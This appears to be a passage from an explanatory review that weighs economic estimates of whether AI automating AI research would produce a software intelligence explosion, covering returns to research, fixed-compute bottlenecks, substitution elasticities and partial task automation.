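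The value of λ is harder to defend. A λ above 1 means that adding researchers makes each of them more productive, and at this value doubling their number makes progress about 2.6 times faster. Yet Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated work as an obstacle to an explosion. With the same r but Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years. With their p of 0.3, which also allows for fixed experiment compute, it would take about six years.

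Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates of r may be too high for a fixed stock of chips. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. The calculation also leaves out data shortages, although they expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress. AI systems can generate and check their own training data in mathematics and coding, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how widely this will work.

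### A century of progress in a decade

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how AI researchers would affect technology as a whole. They use the same kind of evidence about r to estimate a roughly even chance of an accelerating software feedback loop. Their main claim is that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and this claim does not depend on such a loop.

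Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because models become about ten times cheaper to run and the supply of chips to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as humans, total research effort would grow at close to AI's rate. However, much of this growth comes from hardware. Even the tenfold figure rests partly on growth in effective training compute, which includes a 4.5-fold yearly increase in physical computing power.

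Using a semi-endogenous growth model, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years. Their conservative scenario has no feedback loop and no further growth in training compute. Algorithms still become 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the chips that run AI systems double each year. Together these multiply AI research effort by about ten million over the decade. (The paper later says ten billion, which does not match its own table.)

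That scenario does not need r to exceed 1. In log points, software grows by 0.92 a year and chips by 0.69, so research effort grows by 1.61. If experiments do not hold research back, an r of 0.92/1.61, or about 0.57, is enough to sustain that software growth. The growth in chips alone would multiply AI effort by a thousand, more than the required 600. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* likewise starts from the premise that automating AI research would speed up software progress even without a software intelligence explosion, and assumes that compute keeps growing.

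A summary posted with *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* goes further, saying the conclusion holds even if compute stops scaling completely. The conservative scenario does not support this, because it assumes that only training compute stops growing. If the compute used to run AI systems also stopped growing, r would have to be about 1 for AI researchers to keep improving software 2.5-fold every year for a decade. A lower r could still produce a large gain, but only if software improved faster than that at first.

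MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments, laboratory equipment and slow processes such as drug trials would hold progress back. To allow for this, they multiply the increase in research effort required by their simple model by ten, and round the result up to a 10,000-fold increase. They argue that fields such as mathematics and computer science could make up for slower ones, and that abundant AI labour would make better use of each experiment. The conservative scenario exceeds this requirement by a factor of a thousand, but the margin helps only if more thinking can keep making up for scarce equipment and experiments.

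## Whether fixed compute or unautomated tasks would prevent acceleration

AI companies improved their software during a decade in which they also bought far more computing power for experiments. An estimate of r from those years can therefore overstate the researchers' contribution by including progress that depended on chips. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow rapidly while the number of chips stayed the same, so each researcher would have less and less computing power for testing ideas.

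### Correcting r for fixed compute

To separate the two inputs, put Davidson and Houlden's combination of cognitive labour, L, and experiment compute, E, into Jones's equation:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (L^α · E^(1−α))^λ

Here α is labour's share of research input. At α = 1/3, 1% more labour adds about a third of a percent to research effort, and 1% more compute adds about two thirds. When AI does the research, L rises in proportion to A while E stays the same. The right-hand side becomes a constant times A^(λα−β), which grows only if λα is larger than β. Acceleration therefore requires

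fixed-compute r = λα/β

to exceed 1. This is the ordinary r multiplied by labour's share.

Ho and Whitfill applied the correction to OpenAI. They estimated that research input grew by 1.15 log points a year, giving compute a weight of two thirds on the theory that companies in a competitive market spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. They estimated that training efficiency grew by about 1.1, so the ordinary r is 0.96. Multiplying by labour's share of one third reduces it to 0.32. The same correction reduces their estimates based on paper counts from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

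At an r of 0.32, automation would still speed up software progress, but only to a steady pace. If chips for running AI researchers and chips for experiments both kept growing by 1.3 log points a year, the rate Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI's spending on compute, the equation implies that software would improve about sixfold a year in the long run, compared with threefold now.

The size of the cut depends on labour's share, which nobody has measured well. Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute accounts for between 59% and 75% of research spending. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would put labour's share at 41% and the highest of the paper-count estimates at about 0.8. Spending shows only indirectly how a compute shortage would affect research. One informal guess is that researchers with a tenth of the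 compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted, which implies a labour share of 60%. The language-model estimate would then be 1.13, still just above 1, and the computer vision estimate would fall to about 0.76.

Davidson and Houlden lower r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, to account for fixed experiment compute. Their starting estimate counted authors and ignored compute, so the right multiplier is the fraction of past growth in research input that came from labour. In Ho and Whitfill's figures that fraction is about a quarter, so r would fall by three quarters. A cut of one quarter implies that labour supplied three quarters of the growth. With the equal shares in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, labour would have had to grow three times as fast as experiment compute, which seems unlikely in a period when training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. If the two had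 grown at the same rate, r would drop from 4 to 2, and the remaining adjustments would take it to about 0.8 instead of 1.2.

### When more thinking stops helping

The formula for fixed-compute r keeps Davidson and Houlden's assumption that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps the pace of progress, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they become.

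In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used this possibility to argue against a software explosion. They had no estimate of σ for AI research, so they borrowed one of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, reconstructs the argument. If the two inputs matter equally at today's mix, unlimited labour can multiply the pace of progress by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is about five at σ = 0.7 (Davidson rounds slightly differently and gets six). Since ideas also get harder to find, progress would slow once its pace neared this ceiling.

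The table shows, for several values of σ, the ceiling and the effect of multiplying cognitive labour by 900, the increase that Davidson and Houlden assume at full automation. The figures don't account for duplicated work. The last column shows what a fixed-compute r of 1.2 at today's mix of inputs becomes after the increase.

| σ | Highest possible pace | Pace with 900 times the labour | Fixed-compute r afterwards |
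|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 2 times | Almost 0 |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 5 times | 0.15 |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 10 times | 0.5 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 17 times | 0.8 |
| 1 | No ceiling | 30 times | 1.2 |

Davidson thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, and that within this range compute would matter little until late in an explosion. This is partly right about speed, since the first jump in speed is tenfold even at σ = 0.83, but it is much less convincing about acceleration. As labour becomes abundant, each further doubling of it adds less to research effort, and r falls long before progress reaches the ceiling. At σ = 0.83, r falls from 1.2 to 1 after labour grows only about fivefold.

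In arguing for a high σ, Davidson notes that economists estimate it from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. He adds that estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1. Jones has suggested that this is because businesses need time to find methods suited to a new mix of inputs, and Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to find them in days or weeks.

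The manufacturing estimates are also about the number of workers rather than their quality. In a survey of eight AI researchers for a separate forecast, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. If that is right, an improvement within the human range would be enough to reach Erdil and Barnett's ceiling. Either their σ is too low for AI research or the surveyed researchers overestimate how much talent matters.

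Davidson finds any ceiling below ten implausible. Abundant researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every layer of the software. They could also work on things that need little compute, such as scaffolding. Only one of these approaches has to keep working. This is his judgement after talking to AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply hold that the ceiling is low. He estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

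### Evidence from AI companies' budgets

Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers were strong complements, companies would need them in roughly fixed proportions, so compute's share of their budgets would shrink as its price fell. If companies could easily substitute one for the other, they would buy so much more compute that its share would grow.

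Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this logic to estimate σ for AI research. They assembled 27 firm-years of data on headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then measured how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, and estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, compute and labor substitute easily for each other, and compute would not stop an explosion.

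A second version of the calculation replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. Training runs have grown so quickly that such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute has become cheaper. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1, software progress can explode on fixed compute only if improvements get easier to find as software advances. They consider that implausible, since a fixed staff of humans could then cause an explosion too.

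Neither result is solid. The first version treats raw compute as the right input, but if it were, adding training compute to the statistical model should not have changed the answer, and it did. The second version relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant over the decade, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

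The ratio is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not distort the estimate of σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

### Do useful experiments have to grow with the frontier?

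The two versions disagree because they treat better software differently. Doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. If software improvements increase effective experiment compute by the same factor as the number of AI researchers, both inputs grow in proportion to A. The correction for fixed compute then disappears, and progress accelerates whenever the ordinary r exceeds 1, regardless of σ. This argument is the best available defence of Davidson and Houlden's small correction.

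The argument that efficiency gains let a company run more experiments on a fixed number of chips fails if each experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run. Efficiency gains make the experiment and the full run more powerful by the same factor, so the company can run no more of these experiments than before.

Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. Algorithmic progress did not slow. But the leading companies may have kept up their own experiments by taking a larger share of the world's chips, in which case the global count would be weak evidence of how many experiments they needed.

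Some evidence favours the sceptics. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports a University of Chicago team's finding that the algorithmic improvements that raise capabilities most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Together with the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, this suggests that small experiments would miss many of the most valuable ideas.

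Cunningham and colleagues offer another reading of the same history, in which researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their employers kept scaling up and wanted such algorithms. AI systems confined to a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody has tested how much such a search would find. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover.

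Time is a separate constraint. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones's equation has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an equation in which current software and research effort are complements, so adding many researchers at once soon stops helping until the software has advanced. However, his equation is harder to estimate from data than Jones's.

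### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The analysis so far assumes full automation. Whitfill observes that if AI can do only some of the work, the tasks left to humans can hold back the rest. In the simplest case, r is also multiplied by the share of labour tasks that AI can do, so a fixed-compute r of 1.2 would fall to 0.96 if AI could do 80% of them.

That share can change, because better software can also take over more tasks. Tadepalli models this by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. In his model, the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. He objects to Jones's equation because it implies that enough first-year computer science students are equivalent to Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

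Neither rising capability nor rising efficiency can sustain an explosion alone. If AI does half of the tasks in this model, unlimited AI labour can raise research output only about sixfold, because humans still have to do the other half. If AI does 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. Rising capability lifts the limit but adds no AI labour, because the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so efficiency has to rise too. Each kind of progress has its own rate of return, and both rates must exceed 1 to sustain an explosion.

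The efficiency return is 1.07, the ratio given earlier for the average of four published efficiency rates. For capability, Tadepalli starts from "time horizons" estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and he uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to stand in for those of research tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that humans still do. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software, divides by the growth of research staff, and adjusts for how strongly the tasks depend on one another, which gives a capability return of 3.45.

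That looks comfortably high, but the estimate of how work is spread across task lengths comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting the same formula to all tasks longer than one hour lowers the capability return to about 1.4. Test tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

Tadepalli then drew random values for all the inputs from ranges that span the published evidence.

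| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns exceed 1 and progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only the capability return exceeds 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return exceeds 1 | 7% |
| Neither exceeds 1 | 7% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. It depends on how wide he made each range and where he centred it, and the data come from a period when humans did most of the research. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the variation in outcomes, more than all the other inputs combined.

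The model also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so the 49% does not account for a possible shortage of compute for experiments. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth of 0.92 by Ho and Whitfill's combined growth of labour and compute gives 0.8, even before correcting for a chip supply that stops growing. On the other side, Tadepalli leaves out full automation, since some tasks always remain for humans in his equations. He counts AI with better research judgement than any person only as an efficiency gain.

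### Is AI already speeding up AI research enough?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to model research tasks by asking how much more productive research becomes when AI gets slightly better. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year
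- the gain in research effort from one more point on the index, which is unknown
- the gain in index points from better algorithms, about 6.5 for each log point of efficiency

For progress to sustain its own acceleration, the product must exceed 1, so one extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

In 2026, Anthropic engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent and studies had found no clear benefit from AI. As a rough comparison, that is an average productivity gain of about 9% a point, though the rise could have been much steeper at the end. Reaching 15% a point would have required an almost twelvefold gain over the same period. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and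 Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

Other company figures point to rapid automation:

- In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.
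- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these is a measure of how much faster the software improved. The OpenAI figure measures input, and a large increase in input lowers the estimated return to research unless software progress speeds up to match. Spending more on AI agents can also bring diminishing returns quickly. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain.

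Automating only part of the work can produce a short burst of progress. Suppose a training run has two necessary stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that stage fell to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains in work whose results take few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

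Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. In a 2026 working paper, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek analyse networks in which progress in one area helps research in others. They put the strength of every link into a matrix, and progress accelerates when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the links' combined strength, exceeds 1. For example, suppose a 1% rise in either training or inference efficiency adds 0.8% to further progress in that kind of efficiency and 0.3% to further progress in the other. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they would, because the eigenvalue is 1.1.

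The network can also include the wider economy, where revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data. This could cause acceleration even if r stayed below 1, but it would not be a software intelligence explosion, and its pace would depend on the speed of investment and construction.
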